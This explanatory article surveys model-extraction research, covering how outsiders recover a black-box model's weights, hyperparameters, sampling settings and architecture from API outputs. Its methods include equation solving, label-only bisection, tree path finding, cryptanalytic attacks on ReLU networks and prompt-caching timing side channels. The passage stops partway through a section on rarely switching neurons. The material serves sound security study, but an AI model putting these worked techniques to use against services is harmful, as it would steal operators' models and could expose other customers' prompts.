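# Inferring hidden values of a black-box AI model from its answers: a security problem or a privacy problem?

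## What is hidden inside a black-box model, and what does an answer give away?

Model extraction means using queries to recover the parameters or architecture of a machine-learning model that its operator keeps secret, or to build a copy that behaves like it. The name comes from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Researchers have since extended the idea from small statistical classifiers to commercial chatbots. It works because anyone who sells or shares a model's answers also releases some information about the model.

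A hospital might train a classifier on the records of its past patients. A doctor enters a new patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and the classifier rates the patient's risk of an emergency readmission as low, medium or high. The hospital lets outside clinics use the classifier over the internet for a fee, but shows nobody how it works inside.

### A function with fixed numbers in it

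The classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a risk category. Inside the function are its parameters, such as the weight that multiplies the patient's age. A training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step until the function's outputs match what happened to past patients as closely as it can manage, and after that they stay fixed. A simple classifier may have a few dozen parameters. Language models have between a billion and a trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). A language model is also a function, which takes text and returns a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

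A clinic that queries the hospital's classifier has black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the internals. The queries usually go through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. White-box access means knowing the architecture and the parameters. In their survey of the field, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) use "grey-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a network's layout but none of its weights.

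OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training method. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains both reasons by noting that these models are expensive to train and easier to attack when more is known about them.

### What the operator withholds

A model's hidden values include hyperparameters as well as parameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and that are not learned in training, such as the number of layers in a neural network, the speed at which training changes the weights, and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The hyperparameters that fix a network's shape make up its architecture. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026)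 singles out three architectural facts about language models, which are width (the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer), depth (the number of layers) and total parameter count. Together, these determine what a model costs to run, how much memory it needs and how capable it is.

Other hidden values lie outside the trained function, including the sampling settings that control how a token is picked from a language model's scores. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the *k* likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. None of these settings changes the weights. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature changes how adventurously the system draws from a distribution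 the model has already produced. Outsiders can still infer these settings. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) derives a formula for the temperature that holds even when an API combines it with both top-k and top-p, and *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) distinguishes top-k from top-p sampling using generated text alone.

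Operators also hide instructions in a system prompt, which is text they place before the user's own, for example to set the tone or rule out certain subjects. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes carefully engineered prompts as commercial assets and reviews several methods for reconstructing them.

The training data shaped the hospital's parameters, but they are patients' records and so describe people. Inputs from other users do too, such as a clinic's query about one of its patients. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless count the recovery of training data as a form of model extraction, on the grounds that a model's behaviour originates in its data. That is defensible as a description of technique, but it puts a company's layer sizes and a stranger's medical history in the same category, even though they are different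 people's information.

### From a bare label to the raw scores

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on the form of the answer. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) rank the forms a classifier's answer can take, from a single label up to the complete set of raw scores.

Suppose that for one patient the hospital's classifier computes raw scores of 2 for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high. These raw scores are logits. To turn them into probabilities the classifier applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

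$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The hospital can then decide how much of this to send back.

| What the API returns | Hospital classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | "low" | text only |
| Label and its confidence score | low, 0.665 | each token produced, with its log-probability |
| Top few scores | low 0.665, medium 0.245 | log-probabilities of the few likeliest tokens |
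| All scores | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | log-probabilities of every token in the vocabulary |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | logits of every token in the vocabulary |

A hard label shows which side of a boundary the patient is on, but not how far away the boundary is. A confidence score reveals more, because if the clinic raises the patient's age by a year and asks again, the label will probably stay the same, while the score will change by an amount that depends on the weight for age.

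The last step in the table, from all the scores to the logits, reveals only one more number. In the example, the logarithms of the three probabilities (the log-probabilities) are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the logits minus 2.41. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* states the general rule that log-probabilities equal logits up to one constant common to all tokens. Returning only the top few scores withholds much more, at least for a language model. With three risk categories, the top two scores determine the third because probabilities add up to one. But GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so the top five scores leave out nearly all of them.

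In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial language model whose API returned every logit. Providers typically offered the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and Ellis and colleagues report that most now return only the log-probability of the token produced. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, still returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

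Chauvin and colleagues also suggest how much more information log-probabilities contain than plain text. To detect whether a provider has quietly changed a model, their test sends a one-letter prompt ten times, asks for one token each time, and compares the average log-probabilities with those from an earlier batch. On 290 altered versions of five small open models, it scored 0.915 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. A rival method, which compares 50-token responses to 25 prompts, scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents with the first method and 146 dollars with the second. Slight changes to the weights left a measurable trace in the log-probabilities of a single token, though detecting such a change is much easier than learning what the weights are.

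### The time an answer takes

The time a response takes is also an output, though no operator intends it as part of the answer. Security researchers call this kind of unintended output a side channel.

Many language-model providers save computation by storing their intermediate work on a prompt and reusing it when a later prompt opens with the same words, which also makes the later response faster. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, timed responses from 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected this reuse at eight providers, seven of which shared the stored work across all customers. An outsider could in principle send a guessed prompt, get a quick response, and conclude that another customer had recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

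The same timings that could expose other customers' words also exposed a model's design. OpenAI sells an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had not disclosed which of two common designs it used. In a decoder-only design, the processing of each token depends only on the tokens before it, so stored work on an opening can be reused whatever follows. In an encoder design, each token's processing depends on the whole text, so a new ending makes the stored work unusable. Gu and colleagues saw the speed-up for prompts with the same opening and different endings, which points to a decoder-only model. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after Gu and colleagues alerted them.

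### What counts as success

An outsider who wants the exact parameters of the hospital's model may be unable to get them, because answers alone don't determine the parameters of many neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues explain why using networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its weighted inputs) and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged, as does reordering the units in a layer. Queries can therefore at best identify a family of networks that behave identically. Recovering any one of them, which Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, produces a copy that gives the same answer as the target model on every possible input.

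Short of that, an outsider can build a copy that agrees with the target most of the time, or one that does the same task well. Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the target, including when the target is wrong, and accuracy is how often the copy is correct. Suppose the hospital's classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 patients. A copy that repeats all 1,000 answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that corrects 50 of the mistakes and otherwise gives the same answers has 95% fidelity and 95% accuracy.

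Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* that whether an attacker prefers accuracy or fidelity depends on the motive. Someone who wants to stop paying the hospital's fees wants accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack, for example by looking for inputs that the hospital's classifier gets wrong, wants fidelity, because a copy without the original's mistakes would not reveal those inputs.

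The methods differ too. The usual way to copy a model is to collect its answers and train a new model on them. This can produce a very good classifier, but it is a poor way to get an exact replica. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same answers from a model that classifies pictures of clothing. Even with identical starting values and the data in the same order, which left only small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement reached just 93.7% on ordinary test pictures and 65.7% on random inputs.

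Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to compress their own large models into cheaper ones. The student has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and architecture, so distillation copies the teacher's behaviour without recovering any of its parameters. Usually the aim is a student that is good at the task. A student can be good at the task without closely matching the teacher's answers, which is presumably why *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on text-only APIs, scores each copy's capability and fidelity separately. Some AI developers are accused of running distillation campaigns to copy the behaviour of commercial models.

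### Confidentiality and privacy

Security specialists divide their subject into three aims, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) for federal information security gives a standard version. Confidentiality means keeping access and disclosure within authorised limits. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and availability means people who need it can get it reliably and on time. Working out the hospital's weights breaches confidentiality, slipping false records into its training data damages integrity, and flooding the API until it stops responding attacks availability.

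The statutory definition of confidentiality covers both "personal privacy and proprietary information", so the word alone does not show whether a breach harms a person, a business or both. The same ambiguity appears in research papers. Oliynyk and colleagues, adapting an older scheme, list model extraction under a joint heading of privacy and confidentiality, next to membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

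Privacy is a person's interest in what others learn about them and do with that information. NIST (2020), the US standards agency, describes privacy risk as the problems individuals may experience when somebody processes data, such as embarrassment, discrimination, economic loss or physical harm. It adds that these problems can arise without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the hospital used its own risk scores to turn expensive patients away, the patients would have a privacy complaint even though no secret had leaked and no system had failed. Conversely, if a factory trains a model on the vibrations of its pumps, every weight can leak without affecting anyone's privacy.

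The hospital's classifier is a harder case than the pumps. If someone posing as a clinic sends it data on thousands of invented patients and works out the weights from the scores, the hospital clearly loses something, because it owns the weights, paid for them and kept them secret. But the weights were derived from real patients' records, and it is less clear whether those patients lose anything.

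## How can someone solve for the parameters of a simple model?

If the hospital's classifier is simple enough, the impostor can find its parameters with dozens of invented patients instead of thousands. The impostor collects as many equations as there are unknown parameters, then solves them using ordinary algebra.

### From scores to equations

Logistic regression is a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and it is common in medicine. Suppose the hospital only wants to predict whether a patient will need readmission. The model multiplies each of the patient's features, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one further constant, the bias. It then converts the total into a probability:

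$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

Here **x** is the list of features, **w** is the list of weights, **w·x** is the sum of their products, and β is the bias. Anyone who sees the probability can undo the conversion. Dividing *p* by 1 − *p* gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds is the original total:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$$

The impostor chose **x** and received *p*, so only the weights and the bias are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues call this an equation-solving attack.

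Take a model with two features, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5. The impostor knows none of these three numbers and sends three queries.

| Query | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The top row gives the bias directly. Subtracting it from the other two log-odds gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The impostor now has the whole model and can score any patient without paying the hospital again.

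Queries full of zeros make the arithmetic easy, but other inputs work too, as long as no equation can be derived from the others. If the impostor had sent (2, 0) instead of (0, 1), the log-odds would have been 4.5, which can be calculated from the other two answers, so w₂ would have stayed unknown. Randomly chosen inputs almost never have this problem. Because no query depends on an earlier answer, the impostor can send them all in one batch.

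The number of queries needed depends on the number of features, not on the amount of training data. Tramèr and colleagues trained two-class logistic regressions on six data sets, four public and two they had generated, and recovered every model with *d* + 1 queries, 41 on average. A census data set with 48,842 records and 108 features took 109 queries. A mushroom data set had only a sixth as many records but four more features, so it took 113. This is a problem for a company that charges little for training and hopes to earn the money back on predictions, since a customer could have it train on an enormous data set and then copy the model with about a hundred queries. It also means that the impostor ends up with about a hundred numbers, each shaped by all the patients together (some kernel models are an exception, because they keep training records among their parameters).

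Models with more than two classes take a little more work. The hospital's original classifier, with its low, medium and high risk categories, would have a separate set of weights and a bias for each category, and softmax would combine the three results. Tramèr and colleagues treated the answers from such models as a system of nonlinear equations and solved it numerically, much as a developer would train the model. For a target with five classes and 530 unknown parameters, 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on every input they tested, and 265 queries produced one that agreed on more than 99.7%. Each answer contains five scores, so fewer queries than unknowns can be nearly enough.

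### When the API returns only a label

If the hospital returns only "yes" or "no", the impostor no longer has the numbers on the left of those equations, but can still look for the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label flips. In logistic regression with a 50% cut-off, the boundary is where **w·x** + β = 0, which is a straight line when there are two features.

Bisection finds points on the decision boundary. In the worked example, the input (0, 0) gets a "yes" and (0, 3) gets a "no", so the label flips somewhere between them. The impostor tries the midpoint, (0, 1.5), and gets a "no", so the flip is in the lower half. The next midpoint, 0.75, also gives "no", and 0.375 gives "yes". Each query halves the interval, so twelve locate the flip, at (0, 0.5), to within a thousandth. A search along the other axis finds another flip at (−0.25, 0).

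Putting these two points into the boundary equation gives w₂ = −2β and w₁ = 4β. The weights and bias are therefore in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1, and β is positive because (0, 0) got a "yes". More boundary points won't tell the impostor how large β is, because the total is zero at every one of them and stays zero if all the parameters double. A model with weights of 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 has the same boundary line as the original and gives every patient the same label. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged.

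So labels determine the direction of the boundary and its distance from the origin, but not the size of the weights. The copy therefore lacks the original's degree of confidence. For the input (1, 0), the original returns 0.9241, while the doubled model would return 0.9933. Someone needs the original's confidence to learn which patients the hospital considers borderline, but not to learn which ones it flags.

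Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out the search for linear classifiers with any number of features. They had in mind spammers, who can send test messages to an account and see which ones the filter blocks. The procedure starts from a blocked input and an accepted input, and changes the blocked input's features one at a time to match the accepted input. When the label flips, the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign. The overall scale of the weights is unknowable, so the attacker sets the size of this weight to 1. The attacker then moves to a point close to the boundary and measures how far each of the other features has to change before the label flips again, which is a shorter distance for features with larger weights.

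This depends on being able to move a feature by small amounts. Many real features can't be bisected because they are either on or off, such as whether an email contains a particular word. Lowd and Meek proved that for such features, even finding out whether a given one can ever affect the label is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They also showed that a spammer may be able to evade a filter without knowing this. In a test on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, their algorithm looked for the fewest word changes that would get a spam message through. Up to about a quarter of the runs never found a first word that affected the label. In more than half of the rest, the algorithm came within 17% of the best possible answer, though it typically needed between 9,000 and 261,000 queries.

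An attacker who chooses queries well can need far fewer of them. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) tested an attack that sends random inputs to a logistic regression, gets only labels back and trains a copy on them. On six of seven data sets, halving the error took about four times as many queries. With bisection, by contrast, one more query halves the uncertainty about the boundary's position. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) used methods that choose each query based on the previous answers, and needed 900 labels to recover the largest of its linear models to within an error of 0.0001.

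Some APIs make even bisection unnecessary by returning a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. A rejected loan applicant, for example, might want one. For a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change is parallel to the weight vector. In the worked example, the nearest point to (0, 0) on the boundary is (−0.2, 0.1). The step to that point has the same 2 : −1 proportions as the weights, and the end point shows where the line is. One explanation therefore reveals everything that labels alone could. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves more generally that a small number of targeted queries can recover a linear model's parameters.

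### Finding the paths through a decision tree

A decision tree has no weights to solve for. It applies a series of tests to each patient, such as whether the patient is over 60, and the result of each test determines the next one. The series ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Every patient who reaches the same leaf gets the same score, so changing a patient's age by a year usually doesn't change the score, and when it does, the score jumps.

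A score such as 0.7134 can also identify the leaf that produced it. A leaf's score reflects how the training records that reached it were labelled, and because the records differ from leaf to leaf, the scores usually do too. Tramèr and colleagues built their path-finding attack on these differences.

Suppose the hospital uses a tree, and an invented 50-year-old emergency patient gets a score of 0.71. The impostor changes only the age, first to 0 and then to 100, and gets 0.12 and 0.88. The different scores come from different leaves, so the tree must test age. Bisection shows that the score changes at 40 and at 60. The impostor then sets the age back to 50, changes the admission from emergency to planned, and gets 0.35. So the leaf with the score of 0.71 covers emergency patients between 40 and 60. The other scores belong to leaves that the impostor has not yet explored, so the impostor repeats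 the procedure from each one until no new leaves turn up.

This takes many more queries than solving equations. Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, give the worst case as proportional to

$$l^2 \cdot d \cdot \log_2\frac{b}{\epsilon}$$

where *l* is the number of leaves, *d* the number of features, *b* the range of a feature and ε the precision of the search. The number of leaves appears squared because the attacker visits every leaf and may have to find up to *l* thresholds for each feature while there.

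The attack can also go wrong if two leaves share a label and a score, because the attacker can't tell when a query has moved from one to the other. One tree that Tramèr and colleagues tested, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. Their copy agreed with it on about 92% of test inputs. They raised this to 100% by exploiting the fact that BigML, the company that hosted the tree, accepted queries with some features left blank. If the next test in the tree used a missing feature, BigML stopped there and returned the result for that point. This let the researchers work down from the top of the tree one test at a time.

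Without such outputs, the attack is much weaker. Sander and colleagues found that earlier query-based methods often worked poorly, or not at all, when the API did not return what they needed. Counterfactual explanations are a good substitute. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds the nearest input with a different label, splits the space of possible inputs at that point, and repeats this in each part until no part contains two labels. It produced exact copies of trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also worked on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees and which Tramèr and colleagues had suspected would be harder to extract. But the algorithm requires an API that always returns the closest possible counterfactual and lets the attacker restrict the search to a chosen region, and few real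 services are likely to offer both.

### The 2016 experiments on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues also tried their attacks on commercial services from Amazon and BigML that let customers upload data, have a model trained on it and query the model over the internet. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts, using public data sets as stand-ins for confidential ones, and did so through the ordinary API. On BigML, they used one account to offer the model and another to extract it.

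| Target model | What the attacker saw | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes (local test, average) | scores | 41 |
| The same models | labels only | about 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, three or more classes (local test, average) | scores | 260 |
| The same models | labels only | 26,000 |
| Handwritten digits, on Amazon | scores | 650 |
| Census income, on Amazon | scores | 1,485 |
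| German credit risk tree, on BigML | scores, blank features allowed | 1,150 |
| The same tree | scores, no blank features | 1,722 |

All the copies of the models on Amazon and BigML agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying the census model on Amazon took 149 seconds, 1,485 queries and 15 cents in fees. It took more queries than the 109 in the local test mainly because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into bins before applying the weights, and the researchers had to find the edges of the bins first.

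Amazon did not fully document how it processed the data, so the researchers guessed, tried an extraction under each guess, and kept the one whose copy matched the target. They used the same method to infer which version of multiclass logistic regression Amazon was using. Guessing takes little extra effort because the attacker can test every guess against the same set of answers.

Withholding the scores meant the attacks needed about 50 times as many queries for models with two classes and 100 times as many for those with more. This is an obstacle, but 26,000 queries cost only $2.60 at Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent each. For two-class models, the researchers also found a method that needed fewer queries. They trained a copy, queried the inputs about which the copy was least certain, and trained it again. This took 827 queries on average, and the copy's agreement with the original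 was more than 99%.

These figures describe services as they were a decade ago. AWS no longer updates Amazon Machine Learning or accepts new users for it, according to its page *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* The algebra still works for any API that returns precise scores from a logistic regression.

### Solving for a training setting

The attacks described so far recover what training produced. In *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, Wang and Gong (2018) recovered the strength of regularisation, a setting that the developer had chosen before training.

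Training looks for the weights that make a certain total as small as possible. The total is the model's error on the training data plus a penalty for large weights, multiplied by the regularisation strength λ:

$$\text{total} = L(\mathbf{w}) + \lambda R(\mathbf{w})$$

At the end of training, the slope of the error and λ times the slope of the penalty add up to zero for each weight, just as the slope is zero at the lowest point of a smooth curve. Anyone who can calculate both slopes can solve for λ.

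A model with a single weight shows how. Suppose it predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, its error is the sum of the squared differences, and its penalty is *w*². There are two training records: *x* = 1 with *y* = 2, and *x* = 2 with *y* = 4. A weight of 2 would fit both perfectly, but the trained model has a weight of 1, so the penalty must have pulled it down. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum x\,(y - wx)}{w} = \frac{1\cdot(2-1) + 2\cdot(4-2)}{1} = 5$$

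A model with many weights gives one such equation per weight, all with the same unknown, λ. In practice, training stops near the lowest point rather than exactly at it, so the equations disagree slightly, and Wang and Gong use least squares to find the value of λ that fits them best. For several kinds of regression, their estimates were within 0.01% of the true value.

The attacker needs to already know the training data, the formula that training minimised, and the model's parameters. If the API does not disclose the parameters, an equation-solving attack can recover them. It cannot recover the training data, so the impostor clinic, which has never seen the hospital's patient records, could not use this method.

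Wang and Gong considered a different attacker, a customer of a training service who already has the data and uploads it. The service finds a good value of λ by repeatedly training the model with different values, which is expensive, and does not reveal the result. Wang and Gong tested this attack on Amazon with a data set from a bank, using a separate tuning service to choose λ. They had a model trained on 3% of the training data, extracted its parameters with 200 queries, solved for λ, and then paid for a single training run on all the data with that value. This cost 16 cents, against $1.02 for the full service, and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. Spending about the same amount on the full service for a 15% sample of the data gave a model that was 5.1% less accurate.

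The bank's customers lose no privacy when this happens, because the attacker already had their records. The attacker gains the result of a search that the service wanted to charge for.

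## Can the weights of a neural network be recovered in the same way?

The attack on logistic regression succeeds because a single linear equation holds for every patient. A neural network built from ReLUs instead follows a different linear equation in each region of its inputs. An attacker can work out the weights of individual units from the places where the equation changes, and so solve for the network piece by piece.

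### What a kink reveals

A ReLU unit, or neuron, applies the function max(0, *t*) to *t*, the total of its weighted inputs and bias. The smallest example has one input and one neuron:

$$f(x) = 3\cdot\max(0,\,2x-4) + 1$$

An attacker who does not know the numbers 3, 2, −4 and 1 sends four queries.

| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 |

The first two answers lie on the line *y* = 1 and the other two on *y* = 6*x* − 11. The lines meet at *x* = 2, where the neuron's total, 2*x* − 4, is zero. Such an input is called a critical point, and it appears as a kink on a graph. The neuron is inactive below 2, adding nothing to the output, and active above 2. A fifth query, at *x* = 2, checks this result. It returns 1, which matches both lines, whereas a second kink between 1 and 3 would almost certainly have changed the answer.

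The attacker can now write down a copy that matches the original on every input:

$$f(x) = 6\cdot\max(0,\,x-2) + 1$$

The model's answers depend on the weights 3 and 2 only through their product, 6. No query can recover the two weights individually, because multiplying one and dividing the other by the same positive number never changes the answers.

The attacker also can't tell from a kink alone which side of it the neuron is active on. The formula 6·max(0, 2 − *x*) + 6*x* − 11 gives the same answers again, but its neuron is active below 2 instead of above. The attacker can rule out this formula here because a network with one neuron has nothing else to produce the term 6*x*. In a larger network, other neurons could produce that term, so the attacker needs more evidence.

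### Taking a network apart layer by layer

In a fully connected network, every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the previous layer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the possible inputs into two parts along a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two inputs. Deeper neurons also have boundaries, but these bend wherever they cross an earlier neuron's boundary. Inside any region that no boundary crosses, the network reduces to one linear formula.

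*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) presents the general attack and compares a neural network to a cipher. Both alternate linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, and both contain secret numbers that an attacker can learn about by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. But cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers to withstand this, while developers design networks to be accurate. A small change to a cipher's input scrambles everything after it, whereas a small change to a ReLU network's input usually leaves it in the same linear region, where the attacker can predict the effect.

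The attacker first looks for critical points. They pick a random line through the space of inputs and measure the output's slope at both ends. If the slopes differ, at least one critical point lies in between, and the attacker narrows down its position as in the example.

The attacker then works out the weights of the neuron that caused the kink. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and contributes 3·max(0, 2*a* − *b* − 4) to the output. From a critical point, the attacker takes a small step forward and an equal step back, adds the two answers, and subtracts twice the answer at the critical point. Every other neuron is linear nearby, so its contribution cancels and only the change in slope remains. Divided by the step size, the result is 6 for a step along *a*, 3 for a step along *b*, and 3 for a step along both at once. The sizes of the weights must therefore be in the ratio 2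 to 1, and their signs must be opposite, because equal signs would have given 9 for the combined step.

The result, 2 : −1, is the neuron's signature, meaning its weights up to an unknown common factor. The bias then follows, because the neuron's total is zero at the critical point.

The attacker can't directly choose the inputs to a deeper neuron, but can use the layers already recovered to calculate how any change in the network's input will affect them. At any given critical point, some neurons in the previous layer are inactive, so the attacker learns nothing there about the weights connecting them to the deeper neuron. One critical point might give the weights (2, −1, ?, 5) and another (4, −2, 6, ?). The first two weights have the same ratio in both, so the two sets probably belong to the same neuron, and halving the second set and combining it with the first gives (2, −1, 3, 5).

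The attacker still has to find the sign of the common factor, which determines the side on which the neuron is active. They need the correct sign for every neuron before they can calculate the layer's output. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov relied on trying combinations of signs. The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, from 1,024 for ten neurons to about 10^77 for 256.

Once the attacker knows the signs, they remove the layer from the problem and attack the next one as if it were the first. The recovered neurons come out in an arbitrary order and on an arbitrary scale, but the attacker solves for each new layer using the copy of the previous one, so the new weights compensate for the reordering and rescaling. The last layer makes the copy's outputs match the target's.

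The attack recovered about 100,000 parameters from a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used fewer than half as many queries on a network of the same shape, but its largest error in a single weight was nearly 0.3. The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters.

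### Why depth was so hard

In a paper for Eurocrypt 2024, a cryptography conference, Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need to guess signs. In their main method, the attacker nudges the input in the direction that changes the target neuron the most. If the neuron is active on that side, the change passes through to the output, and if it is inactive, the ReLU blocks it. Other neurons also react, so a single test can give the wrong sign, and the attacker takes a vote over many critical points. The method's running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the network's size, whereas the time needed for guessing doubles with every added neuron.

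They reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 1.2 million parameters, but their experiments assumed that the attacker already had all the signatures. Later that year, Foerster and colleagues tested the complete procedure and found that recovering the signatures was the obstacle. On a network with eight hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, they recovered three layers, then ran the attack on the fourth for 36 hours and found 6 of its 16 neurons.

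*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025; Eurocrypt 2026) identified two reasons. The first is a shortage of independent equations. If only two first-layer neurons are active at a critical point, the signal reaching later layers can vary in at most two directions, so the attacker cannot separate the effects of three weights in a later layer. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the critical points gave equations with a unique solution. Liu and colleagues made at least 90% of the points usable by keeping every possible solution from each point and looking for one that several points share.

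The second reason is that a neuron in a deeper layer can be mistaken for one in the target layer. If none of the neurons in between switch, the layers between the two act as a single linear formula, and the deeper neuron's critical points can produce a consistent signature in the wrong layer. To detect these errors, Liu and colleagues follow the supposed boundary to other parts of the input space. If it bends where no recovered neuron could have bent it, the neuron lies deeper.

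With these corrections, they carried out the attack from start to finish on two trained networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. One recognised digits and the other objects such as cats and trucks. The attack recovered 99.7% of the digit network's effective weights, those that can influence its output on the inputs considered. That percentage overstates the attack's success, because about 93% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of inputs unaffected by any missing weight, which was only 75%. A single missing weight in the seventh layer affected 11% of inputs. On a third network, with 16 neurons per layer, small numerical errors had built up so much by the seventh layer that the attack stopped.

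### Following the decision boundary

All of these attacks need the network's raw output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that several research groups had described returning only labels as a defence. The paper presented the first attack to get around this defence, but it worked only on limited kinds of model and required exponential time. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method that they argued runs in polynomial time.

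The one-neuron example shows why labels can be enough. Suppose a classifier takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and answers "yes" when *y* is greater than *f*(*x*). Its decision boundary is the graph of *f*. An attacker who sees only labels can fix *x* at 0, 1, 3 and 4 in turn and use bisection to find the value of *y* at which the label flips. These values are 1, 1, 7 and 13, the same four numbers the attacker earlier read directly from the outputs. The decision boundary bends at (2, 1) because that is where it meets the neuron's own boundary, the vertical line *x* = 2.

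In a larger network, the attacker finds two inputs with different labels, bisects between them to reach the decision boundary, and follows it until it bends. Each bend reveals less than a critical point does when the attacker can see logits, because the attacker learns which way the boundary runs on either side but not how steeply the scores change. In the example, the bend is one point on the neuron's line and does not show that the line is vertical. The attacker needs at least two bends caused by the same neuron to get a signature, and has to work out which bends come from the same neuron.

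To find the signs, the 2025 method starts at a bend in the decision boundary and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches. The shorter walk is probably on the active side, where changes pass through to later layers. The method needs between 100 and 1,000 bends per neuron, and the researchers tested it on trained networks only with access to the target's internals. They later ran a complete black-box attack on an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, but they had chosen its weights in a way that makes the signs much easier to find.

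### Neurons that almost never switch

An attacker can find a neuron's boundary only if some of the inputs tried fall on each side of it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) base an objection on this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, to recognise digits and items of clothing, and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. For the most lopsided neurons in each layer, the chance that an input would put them in their rarer state fell exponentially with depth. In a search that collected a million bends, each neuron's share was roughly proportional to how often it switched.

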